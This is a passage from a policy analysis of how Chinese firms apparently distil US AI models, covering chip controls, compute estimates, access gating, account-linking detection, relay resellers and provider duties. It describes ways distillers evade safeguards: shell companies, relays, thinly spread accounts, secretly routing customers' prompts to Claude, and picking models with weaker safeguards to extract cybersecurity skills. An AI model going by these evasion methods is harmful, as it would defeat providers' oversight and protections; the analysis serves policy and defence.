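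US officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was passing chips on to China. In May 2025 they asked NVIDIA for its sales records, and in June NVIDIA stopped selling to the company. Around the same time, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the case in October 2025. The Commerce Department did not act until 23 November 2026, after a scandal over NVIDIA's ties to a former Megaspeed executive had put the case in the news. It added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, which names parties that nobody may export controlled goods to without a licence.

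Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason given for the listing, a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diversion. The listing contains no finding that any of them diverted chips. BIS will apply a presumption of denial to any licence application. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips, and said it would use all legal avenues to challenge the listing. Singapore's government is still carrying out its own investigation. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that the chips only passed through the country, which makes it harder to show that anyone broke Singapore's laws.

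Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, doubted that the listing would block sales of AI chips. NVIDIA's chips are made in Taiwan, and this listing lacked the footnote that extended earlier listings of this kind to foreign-made products containing American technology. BIS replied that its general rules already cover advanced chips made abroad, so the footnote would have added nothing. Morrison Foerster's account supports BIS on this point, since the November rule kept the worldwide reach of those general rules.

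A more serious weakness is the delay. NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government listed it, so the listing can only have affected other suppliers, and it doesn't recover any chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for delaying the listing. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China. If Trump's account is right, trade diplomacy delayed enforcement, and better inspections would not have sped it up. The November rule also reflects the dispute, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Lawmakers from both parties want to add stricter chip controls to the year-end defence bill.

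The case also suggests that the new ownership checks will be hard to carry out. The government had two years, NVIDIA's records and an interview with the chief executive, and it still alleged only a risk. A data-centre operator deciding whether a customer is Chinese-owned will usually have only a few company documents and a strong commercial interest in accepting them.

### How many chips the distillation itself needs

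Even perfect enforcement would affect distillation only as far as distillation needs chips. The running example, with its 32 billion active parameters and 39 billion tokens of teacher output, makes it possible to estimate how many. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the data takes

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (39 \times 10^9) \approx 7.5 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. An H100 can do 989 trillion a second at 16 bits, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of their peak speed, the run takes

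$$\frac{7.5 \times 10^{21}}{0.4 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times 3{,}600} \approx 5{,}300$$

H100-hours. On 760 H100s, about the number that equals the November rule's threshold, that is seven hours.

The 40% is a reasonable assumption. DeepSeek reported that pretraining V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.66 million H800 GPU-hours. By the same formula, the chips averaged about 35% of their 16-bit peak.

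The number of tokens is much less certain. Training on 13 to 117 billion tokens, the plausible range, would take between two and 21 hours, and training on the data three times would triple those figures. Lambert's highest estimate, 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, would take three days. So the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and training would still take only a few days.

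Memory sets a higher minimum number of chips than processing power does. The example's student has about a trillion total parameters, and common training methods use roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including the values kept only for training. That comes to 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s. Training on 200 H100s would take a little over a day. Techniques that adjust only a small part of the model need fewer chips.

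The chips don't have to be very advanced either. A thousand H20s, each with about a sixth of an H100's processing power, would finish in about 32 hours if they reached the same share of their peak speed. A distiller could also rent 700 H100s in a data centre with no other Chinese customers, and the operator would stay below the licence threshold.

Anthropic's argument therefore fails for the step of training a student model on a teacher's answers, because no plausible chip control could prevent a run this small. The argument is stronger if "distillation" includes everything a developer must do to get a competitive model from those answers. Reinforcement learning, for example, runs on the developer's own chips even if Claude grades the attempts.

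### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving

Suppose the developer in the example also has to pretrain the student, and uses 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3. This takes $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or 2 million H100-hours at the same 40% utilization. The 760 H100s would need about 110 days, not counting earlier small experiments and failed runs.

A large company could still do it quickly. Several Chinese internet companies reportedly have about 10,000 H200s each, and an H200 calculates as fast as an H100. With that many chips, pretraining would take eight or nine days if the work divided perfectly, and perhaps two weeks in practice. The chips already in China are enough to train a model like this one. The controls matter more for the next model, which may be ten times as expensive to train, and for how many ideas a company can test at once.

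The computing needed for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because developers rarely publish it. The Nature version of DeepSeek's R1 paper reports about 147,000 H800-hours, most of them for the sister model R1-Zero. R1 has about as many active parameters as the example's student. On 760 chips, the same training would take eight days, nearly thirty times as long as the fine-tuning. But DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on problems with short, checkable answers. Training a coding agent could take more computing, because one attempt may last hours and many attempts fail. If a developer used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the 760 chips would need another 110 days.

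Chip controls restrict reinforcement learning less reliably than they restrict pretraining. In pretraining, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so they need to be close together. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks are largely independent, so a developer could generate them in separate data centres or on slower chips with fast memory, such as the H20. A developer that spreads the work over rented sites might keep each site below the threshold, although BIS could treat the sites as linked if they share work as a single system.

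Once the model is finished, the developer needs chips to run it for customers. A student model with 32 billion active parameters takes about 64 billion operations per token. Assuming a popular service handles a trillion tokens a day and its chips reach 10% of peak speed, it needs about 7,500 H100s running around the clock, ten times the threshold.

| Stage | Main assumption | H100-hours | Time on 760 H100s |
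|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 39 billion tokens, one pass | 5,300 | 7 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | as much as for R1 | 147,000 | 8 days |
| Pretraining | 15 trillion tokens | 2 million | 110 days |
| Serving | a trillion tokens a day | 180,000 per day | ten times too few chips |

A developer can avoid part of the serving cost by publishing the weights, as many Chinese companies do. Other companies then run the model on their own chips, including American companies that can buy as many as they like. The developer gives up some revenue but still gets a widely used model.

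Chinese chips can also replace some of the American ones. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a press report that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as good as NVIDIA's NVL72, a system built from Blackwell chips. According to the same report, Huawei would have the capacity to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The committee objected that Huawei achieves such results by linking ever more chips that are individually weaker. CloudMatrix combines 384 chips, while the NVL72 combines 72. A developer who buys Huawei's system gets the computing power but needs more chips, more electricity and more work on software. The developer also competes for a limited supply, and the figure of a few million is a forecast.

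Export controls thus slow base model development most, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning and serving. They hardly slow fine-tuning on answers from another company's model.

### Whether scarce chips encourage distillation

The controls may also give Chinese developers a stronger reason to distil. Lambert's experience and the scaling experiments by Busbridge and colleagues suggest that a teacher model helps most when computing is scarce. If so, each tightening of the chip rules makes fraudulent access to Claude or GPT more valuable, and their providers have to deal with the consequences.

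The size of this incentive depends on how much computing the answers replace. Without a teacher, the developer in the example could have its own model write the 39 billion tokens. If it kept one attempt in ten and its chips generated text at 5% of their peak speed, this would take about 140,000 H100-hours, or nearly eight days on the 760 chips. Distillation saves this computing, which is considerable for a developer of this size but only about 7% of what pretraining uses, so it makes up for a small part of the computing that the controls take away.

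This calculation assumes that the developer's model can solve one problem in ten. If the model can't solve the problems at all, more attempts won't help, and the teacher's answers may be far more useful than the chips they save. Developers also have the most reason to distill in these cases, with or without export controls. A shortage of chips can't be the only motive, since Google reported distillation attempts from all over the world, including places where anyone can buy an H100, and Alibaba had its own chips and was among the approved buyers of H200s.

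Developers therefore still need chips and still have reason to distill. The US government would lose more than it gained by relaxing the controls to make distillation less attractive, because a developer with more chips could pretrain a stronger base model and keep distilling.

Chip controls have the least effect on developers that do no pretraining. A small company can download an open-weight base model and fine-tune it on a teacher model's answers with a few hundred rented chips, without coming near a licence threshold. Its progress depends on other companies continuing to publish better base models, so the controls affect it only indirectly, when those companies fall behind or stop releasing their weights.

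## Restricting who may use a model

Training on 39 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes few chips, but the distiller first has to get the answers. Access gating means deciding who may use a model, from where, how much and after what checks. It has not stopped large-scale distillation. Anthropic tightened its checks in February 2026, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes about 190 million further exchanges to five Chinese companies, over 151 million of them to Alibaba. DeepSeek accounted for 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure and 12.1 million in two weeks of July. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

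### From country bans to no release

The simplest restriction is a ban by country. The provider refuses sign-ups and requests from places it doesn't serve, and may also require a phone number from a country it serves and a payment card with a matching billing address. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude China. The ban stops people who make no effort to hide where they are and companies that don't want to break a contract, but a Chinese company can still open an account through its office in Singapore.

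In September 2025, Anthropic began to restrict access by ownership. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes any organisation controlled from a country such as China, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic wanted to prevent distillation, and it also feared that Chinese law could force such organisations to share data or help the intelligence services. The rule works against subsidiaries that buy in their own name, but not against shell companies that hide their owner, such as the one Anthropic says MiniMax set up to resell access to Claude and GPT.

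OpenAI and Google had not gone as far by the summer of 2026. Both companies confirmed that they supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that cites the Financial Times. All three parent companies are on a US Defense Department list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. OpenAI replied that it bars direct use from China but lets some Chinese-backed companies use its services from permitted countries. Google pointed to its "strong protections" (Combs, 2026, *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*).

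An identity check ties an account to credentials that are harder to produce in bulk than email addresses. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for this only in some cases, such as when a user seeks access to certain capabilities or when there are signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an excluded country. It bans suspected accounts that fail the check.

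OpenAI introduced a similar check in 2025 for organisations that want its most advanced models. Singh (2025) reported that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so verifying 1,000 organisations in that time would have required IDs from 1,000 people. Passing the check no longer guarantees access, because OpenAI requires a separate review for some models. The reporting on Google describes bans on suspicious accounts but no comparable identity check.

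Volume limits cap how many requests an account may send. How much they would hinder a distiller depends on how thinly it spreads its requests, and Anthropic's September figures show large differences:

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Z.AI | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
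| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

With a cap of 100 exchanges a day per account, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts on its busiest day, which is a real obstacle. The cap would not have affected Xiaomi or Moonshot if they spread their requests evenly. It would also hinder many programmers, because a coding agent sends a new request each time it reads a file or runs a command, and can easily send hundreds in a day.

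A provider can also release a model only to partners it has vetted, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models, or keep the model in-house. Either choice shuts out most distillers and nearly all honest customers.

### Finding accounts that belong together

Some distillers get past every check at sign-up, so providers also search for them among existing customers. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* lists the warning signs in the US agencies' September advisory, including logins to one account from many network addresses, round-the-clock use without the pauses a person would take, and new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. Any of these can be innocent. For example, a company that processes documents overnight may also use a model without pauses.

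Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when distillers are rare. Imagine a provider with 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and a test that catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 23,750 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{23{,}750}{23{,}750 + 99{,}750} \approx 19\%$$

If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lose about four honest customers for each fraudulent account it removed. The test would have to wrongly flag fewer than three in 10,000 legitimate accounts for nine in ten flags to be correct.

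Linking accounts is an easier way to improve the result. The provider might be able to sort accounts into groups of ten using shared payment methods and synchronised timing, the clues Anthropic used against DeepSeek. It could then act only when the test flags at least three accounts in a group, which would happen by chance in about one in 8,800 honest groups. Even if every honest account belonged to such a group, the provider would wrongly flag only about 114 groups, while catching practically all of the 2,500 fraudulent groups. About 96% of the flagged groups would therefore be fraudulent.

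The test could also be much weaker and still be useful. If it caught only half of fraudulent accounts, a threshold of three flags out of ten would still identify almost 95% of fraudulent groups.

This calculation assumes that the test's mistakes are independent, but in practice they often aren't. Ten students who run the same experiment before the same deadline, on accounts their university pays for, look a lot like a distiller's pool. If one honest group in a thousand resembled a distiller in this way, the provider would wrongly flag about 1,000 more groups, and only 69% of its flags would be right, though that is still far better than 19%.

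Anthropic says it tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts so that it can act against all of them together. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking accounts may identify a reseller without showing which of its customers are distilling.

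Distillers can hide many of the links by using separate payment cards and home internet addresses. But their prompts still have to reach the model, so a provider can look for repetitive requests.

Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way around this too, according to Anthropic. They secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models', and saved exchanges for training. Because the prompts came from real people with many different tasks, they lacked the repetition that usually reveals distillation. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage from Chengdu, and the request went to Claude.

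### Resellers and the trade in conversations

The resellers that distillers use belong to a larger market that also serves ordinary users in China. According to Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, some businesses in this market supply accounts, others run the relay servers known as transfer stations, and others sell access to the public. If a provider bans one relay operator, the account suppliers and customers remain, and another operator can take over within hours.

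The trade in access to American models is fairly open. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describe an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell such access full time. Customers pay in yuan and send their requests to the reseller, which forwards them through accounts registered abroad. The provider sees the reseller's network address and account but not the customer's.

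Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning, and later more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so a provider can't block the relay market by refusing traffic from a few hosts.

Team Cymru could not tell how much of this traffic was distillation. It found 17 relays that connected directly to Anthropic's API. They sent about 81 gigabytes to the API and received 1.4 gigabytes, which is about 350 million tokens at four bytes per token, or less than 1% of the running example. The imbalance isn't clear evidence of distillation either, because a coding agent normally resends the whole conversation with each request. The number of relays shows how easy Claude is to reach from China, but not how many of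 the relays' customers are training models.

Resellers typically charge one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar, and Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%. They can charge so little because they often pay little. Some collect the free credit that providers give to new accounts. Others resell unused quotas or discounts meant for universities and companies. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that the security company Okta also found resold startup credits. Stolen credit cards are another source, according to Willison's (2026) summary of an investigation into the market.

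A programmer with a flat $200 monthly subscription can often use tokens that would cost far more than $200 through the API. A reseller can take advantage of this difference by dividing one subscription among several people. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested 17 relays that resell model access and found that many secretly substituted cheaper models. What the relays sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with almost 84% for the real model. A distiller that buys from such a relay may unknowingly train on a weaker model's answers, so it has to spend time checking them.

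Cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface, are lawful businesses, but they make it harder for a developer to see who is using its model. The think tank analysis *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) notes that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their prompts and outputs with model developers. Honest companies want that privacy, but it also means Anthropic may see little of what a distiller does with Claude on Amazon's servers. An aggregator may send requests under its own credentials and divide them among several hosts, so each host sees only part of a campaign.

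A distiller can avoid contacting the provider by buying conversations that relay operators have saved. Some Chinese developers told Qian that the profit comes from selling these records, but Qian could not verify this. In September, Anthropic reported that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that recorded their users' exchanges.

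Access gating can't stop a distiller from buying records of ordinary users' exchanges with a model, because the provider has already answered those users' requests. But the distiller can't choose the questions in those records, and may have to sort through a great deal of routine work to find examples of a skill its own model lacks.

### What the answers cost

Assume that the provider in the running example charges $15 per million tokens of output. The 39 billion tokens then cost

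$$39{,}000 \times 15 = 585{,}000$$

dollars. The plausible range of 13 to 117 billion tokens gives a cost of $195,000 to $1.76 million. Providers also charge for the requests, usually at a lower rate. If each of the 13 million requests contained 10,000 tokens and these cost $3 per million, they would add $390,000.

At resale prices of 10% to 30% of the official price, the answers would cost between $58,500 and $175,500. These are prices for ordinary customers, and a reseller may not be able to supply a whole campaign as cheaply. For example, Anthropic's free credit was $5 per account, so a distiller would need 117,000 new accounts to pay for the running example with free credit alone. However, Okta found packages that limit requests but not tokens, which suits a distiller who wants long answers.

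The distiller could also have its own model write the training data. The earlier estimate for this was 140,000 H100-hours, on the assumption that the model solves one problem in ten. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the options compare as follows:

| Source of the 39 billion tokens | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hosted model at the official price | $585,000 |
| The distiller's own model | $350,000 |
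| Hosted model at 30% of the official price | $175,500 |
| Hosted model at 10% of the official price | $58,500 |

At the official price, Claude would cost more than the chips it replaces, so the distiller would use it mainly for problems its own model can't solve. At resale prices, Claude is the cheapest option even for problems the distiller's model can sometimes solve. Restricting access could therefore make distillation less attractive just by forcing distillers to pay the full price, but people in a banned country currently often pay less than legitimate customers.

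Stricter identity checks might change this. Alibaba's spring campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account, and at that rate the running example would need 11,300 accounts. Qian notes that iris scans for the digital identity project Worldcoin sold for under $30 on an earlier black market. If each account required an identity at that price, the distiller would pay up to $340,000 more. A real document and a live selfie might cost more than an iris scan. But the added cost is much lower if the provider checks only suspicious accounts, and a reseller can spread it over many customers.

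None of these sums is large for an established AI company. Pretraining the student in the example takes 2 million H100-hours, which cost $5 million at the same rental rate. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, at 3,000 tokens each, would have cost about $6.8 million at the official price. Such prices might deter a small laboratory, but probably not Alibaba.

### Where distillers go after a ban

When one provider tightens its checks, distillers can switch to another. Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to a Reuters report cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* described a similar move by many Chinese developers. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's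 Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google had noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for Gemini 4 and was banning suspicious accounts.

Z.AI's attempt to distil cybersecurity skills shows that a distiller may choose a model for its weaker safeguards. Anthropic says that Z.AI first tried Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Z.AI's employees chose these two because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Z.AI apparently used the other company's model to solve cybersecurity problems and Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the solutions.

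These moves suggest that the bans had some effect, since Moonshot is unlikely to have changed teachers without a reason. How much a developer loses from a ban depends on how good the next available model is. Several American companies offer models of similar quality for coding and reasoning, and the agent experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the best performer isn't always the best teacher. A distiller may therefore need only a few weeks to adjust to a ban by one company.

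A simultaneous crackdown by all the leading providers would be more serious. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that American restrictions on chips and models were threatening methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. But such a crackdown would require Google to be as strict as Anthropic, and resellers could still sell the records they have already saved.

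### What honest users and providers lose

Most people excluded by a country ban have done nothing wrong. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. They can do without it or use a relay that may record their work and give them a cheaper model. Anthropic found names, contact details and working passwords in conversations that Chinese companies had forwarded to Claude, which shows the danger to users' privacy.

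The ban also helps distillers indirectly, because honest users in China pay for the relays and their varied requests hide the distillers' requests. If Anthropic sold directly to individuals in China who proved their identity, it would win some of these customers from the resellers. But this might not reduce distillation much, because a Chinese AI company could ask hundreds of employees to open genuine accounts. Anthropic's other reasons for excluding China would also still apply.

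Access restrictions also burden customers in permitted countries. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and startups because fraudsters had often posed as them, so an honest student or new company has to prove more than an established customer does. Users also have to trust another company, Persona, with their ID and selfie. In the forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a paying customer complains that they passed the ID check but were still refused access, with no explanation or second attempt. One complaint doesn't show how common this is. Explaining refusals in detail would help fraudsters as well as honest customers.

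Asking for identification does less harm than an immediate ban. In the example with 10 million accounts, the provider could ask all 123,500 flagged customers to verify their identity. If 60% of the fraudulent accounts failed and 5% of the honest customers failed or refused, it would ban 14,250 fraudulent accounts and about 5,000 honest ones, compared with nearly 100,000 honest ones under an immediate ban. The other 9,500 fraudulent accounts would remain, with verified identities.

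Providers also give up revenue. Anthropic's ownership rule could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). That is hundreds of times the official price of the answers in the running example. The rule therefore makes more sense if Anthropic expects a distilled competitor to cost it far more, or if its main concern is national security, than as a way to protect API revenue. OpenAI and Google have kept some of this kind of revenue and may have gained some of the customers Anthropic turned away.

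### Withholding a model

All the restrictions so far still let someone outside the company receive a model's answers and save them. Withholding the model from everyone outside the company is the only form of access gating that prevents distillers from seeing its outputs and training on them.

The best evidence comes from Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations can use. By September, Anthropic had detected campaigns by seven Chinese companies against its publicly available models but no attempts against either Mythos model, though it can report only the attempts it notices. Still, a distiller has no ordinary way to open a Mythos account, and resellers can't collect free credit for a model that isn't open to public sign-up.

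Vetted partners can still save a model's answers, pass them on or lose them to hackers, so limited release doesn't protect a model quite as well as withholding it. The risk grows with the number of partners, and Anthropic has announced that it is extending Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations access to Mythos for security work, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A large distillation campaign would be easier to spot among these partners than among millions of customers. If the 13 million exchanges in the running example were spread evenly over 150 partners, each would account for almost 87,000, and Anthropic would know whom to ask about them.

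The US government briefly went further by placing export controls on Fable and Mythos. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Uren thinks they would probably have prevented Chinese distillation of the two models, but only because they kept practically everyone from using the models. He expects the resale market to adapt to anything less than an outright ban.

A model used only inside the company can still influence models outside it. Developers routinely use their strongest models to train the ones they sell, so a distiller who queries the public model may indirectly copy some of the internal model's skills. The company may also publish proofs, software or research that the internal model produced. Outsiders can train on that material, but there is far less of it than a distillation campaign collects, and they can't choose the questions.

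A company that withholds a model has to recover the model's cost without selling it. The company can use the model for its own research and products, but hospitals, programmers and scientists elsewhere get no direct benefit, and independent researchers can't test the model for dangerous behaviour. If a competitor releases an equally good model, customers and distillers will both use that one, and the company will have lost revenue without doing much to hinder distillers.

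Delaying a model's release costs a company less than withholding it permanently. A company that waits six months loses six months of sales, but nobody can distill the model during that time. Distillers can start as soon as the model comes out, and MiniMax allegedly did so with a new Claude model within 24 hours. The delay is most useful if the company can use the time to build a better model.

A provider can also withhold particular abilities. Anthropic concluded from several cases of biological research that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Relatively few customers need those capabilities, so most would lose little. Withholding programming ability would affect more customers because it is a large part of what they pay for, but it is also among the skills that distillers want most.

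## Duties on model, cloud and data-centre providers

Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies is its own policy, which it could drop at any time. A provider duty would remove that choice by requiring companies that supply models or computing to check, record or report something, and penalising them if they didn't. A sanction, by contrast, penalises the distiller. For example, MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company to resell access to Claude and GPT. Anthropic and OpenAI can close the shell company's accounts, and the US government can punish MiniMax. Under a provider duty, a regulator could also ask whether the companies that supplied the shell company had tried to find out who owned it.

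### What the law requires so far

As of December 2026, US law requires almost nothing like this of companies that sell access to models. The nearest equivalent is the November chip rule, which requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers. The rule applies to large amounts of computing, so it doesn't cover a reseller that only passes on prompts.

The Commerce Department proposed wider checks in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of the people behind each account, keep the records for two years after the account closed, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had put none of this into force by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting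 requirement.

These checks would have missed most distillation anyway. They applied to computing on which customers can run their own software, not to ready-made services such as a chatbot's API. A cloud company might have noticed a distiller renting chips to train the student model, but an order of 5,300 H100-hours, as in the running example, is unremarkable.

NSTM-4, the April 2026 White House memorandum in which Kratsios warned of distillation campaigns, puts no duties on companies either. He addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the memorandum commits the administration to telling AI companies about distillers' tactics and identities, helping the companies coordinate, developing best practices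 with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The September advisory's list of warning signs delivered part of this.

Critics wanted the US government to do more. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the promised actions would make some difference but compared them to the government's ineffective measures against 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a US think tank, objected that NSTM-4 ignored both chip exports and the renting of chips abroad. The Commerce Department's November rule has since addressed much of the renting.

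Congress is considering several proposals. In October, two members of the House introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write voluntary standards against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Two other proposals are amendments to the annual defence bill, offered in June. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share threat data. Huizenga (2026) offered the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which is mainly a sanctions bill, as a separate division of that bill.

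The House text of 8 December, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, none of which is the one Huizenga proposed. His proposal is therefore not in the text as drafted, but a shorter version could be in a division such as "Other Matters". Latta's exemption could also be in the text, since he drafted it as a single section of a larger title. Neither proposal was law on that date.

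| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer investigation under the November chip rule | data centres, foreign chip factories, exporters | in force |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | proposed in 2024, not in force |
| NSTM-4 | federal agencies | in force, without duties on companies |
| NIST standards under the AI Cyber Defense Act | model providers that choose to follow them | House bill |
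| Antitrust exemption for threat data | companies that share it | amendment offered in June, not law |
| Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum | the Forum's members | voluntary |

### Who profits from a distiller's requests

The case for making providers act rests on their incentives. A provider earns money from a distiller's requests, while part of the harm falls on rival developers and, if the student model ends up helping a hostile military, on the public. Suppose a provider makes a profit $m$ on a campaign, and stopping the campaign would cost it $k$, including the honest customers it would turn away by mistake. Stopping it would also save the provider a loss of $h_p$ and everyone else a loss of $h_o$. The provider gains from acting only if

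$$h_p > m + k$$

but acting is worthwhile for the provider and everyone else together if

$$h_p + h_o > m + k$$

In the running example, the requests and answers cost $975,000 at the official price. If a third of that is profit and stopping the campaign costs $200,000, the provider gains from stopping it only if the campaign would do the provider more than $525,000 of harm. A provider that expected $400,000 of harm would let the campaign continue, even if its rivals and the public stood to lose another $1 million.

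This describes resellers well. They have no model for a distiller to copy, so $h_p$ is close to zero, and IAPS points out that their revenue grows with the volume of distillation. Cloud platforms are somewhere in between. They earn money from other companies' models, but some also own a stake in the developer, as Amazon does in Anthropic.

It fits the leading developers less well, because they lose customers if a competitor distils their model into a cheaper one. Anthropic, for example, adopted its costly ownership rule without being legally required to.

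But a developer's loss from distillation gives it a reason to act only if acting would prevent the loss. When OpenAI and Anthropic blocked Moonshot, it reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models. If Moonshot can train an equally good model from those, Anthropic has given up revenue and still faces the same competitor. Each developer may therefore do too little on its own, even if distillation harms all of them. This is a better argument for imposing duties on large developers than the claim that they profit from distillers.

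It also explains why the weakest provider matters so much. If $p_i$ is what provider $i$ charges for the answers and $e_i$ is the cost of getting past its checks, a distiller who can use any of them pays

$$C = \min_i\,(p_i + e_i)$$

Suppose a distiller would pay a total of $500,000 at one provider, $600,000 at a second and $900,000 at a third. If the cheapest provider tightened its checks until its total reached $1 million, the distiller would switch to the second and pay only $100,000 more.

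Some answers are more useful to a distiller than others, which the formula ignores. A small company with a mediocre model and no checks does little to weaken other providers' defences. A small reseller of Claude weakens them much more, because it sells the same answers as Anthropic. Open-weight models have no provider to put a duty on, so no duty can raise the distiller's cost much for any skill that can be distilled well enough from them.

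The least certain part of the argument is how much distillation harms the public. Nobody has measured how much it contributes to the accused companies' models, and the public also benefits when those companies publish cheap open-weight models that others can build on. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer duties that cost providers little.

### Checking customers and keeping records

A know-your-customer duty requires a provider to verify who its customers are and who owns them. It could apply to developers, cloud platforms, aggregators and authorised resellers. The cost depends mainly on how many customers the law covers. If an automated ID check costs $2, a provider with 10 million accounts would spend $20 million to check them all. If the law exempted accounts that send fewer than 50 requests a day, and 5% of accounts still had to be checked, the provider would spend $1 million. But this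 would have exempted most of the accounts in the Moonshot and Xiaomi campaigns, which sent few requests from each account.

Finding out who owns a company takes longer than checking an ID because someone has to trace the chain of shareholders. A data centre with a few dozen large customers can spend days on each, but a model provider with hundreds of thousands of business accounts can't. Even a government may not reach a firm answer, as the Megaspeed case shows. The law could require full ownership checks only for the largest business customers. This would make it riskier to run a whole distillation campaign through one shell company, but it wouldn't help against thousands of small accounts in real people's names.

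Keeping records is cheap by comparison. The requests and answers in the running example come to about 169 billion tokens, or roughly 680 gigabytes of text, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A provider that keeps records can still work out which accounts took part in a campaign it recognises late, and investigators can compare those accounts with another provider's.

The text of conversations is sensitive because it contains customers' private business. Distillers also buy this text from resellers, so a law that made every provider store conversations for years would create large collections of training data that could be stolen. A narrower duty could require providers to keep only names, payment details, network addresses and the number of requests. These records would be enough to link accounts, but not to show what the requests were for. Investigators could ask a provider to preserve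 the text for particular accounts.

### Reporting suspected campaigns

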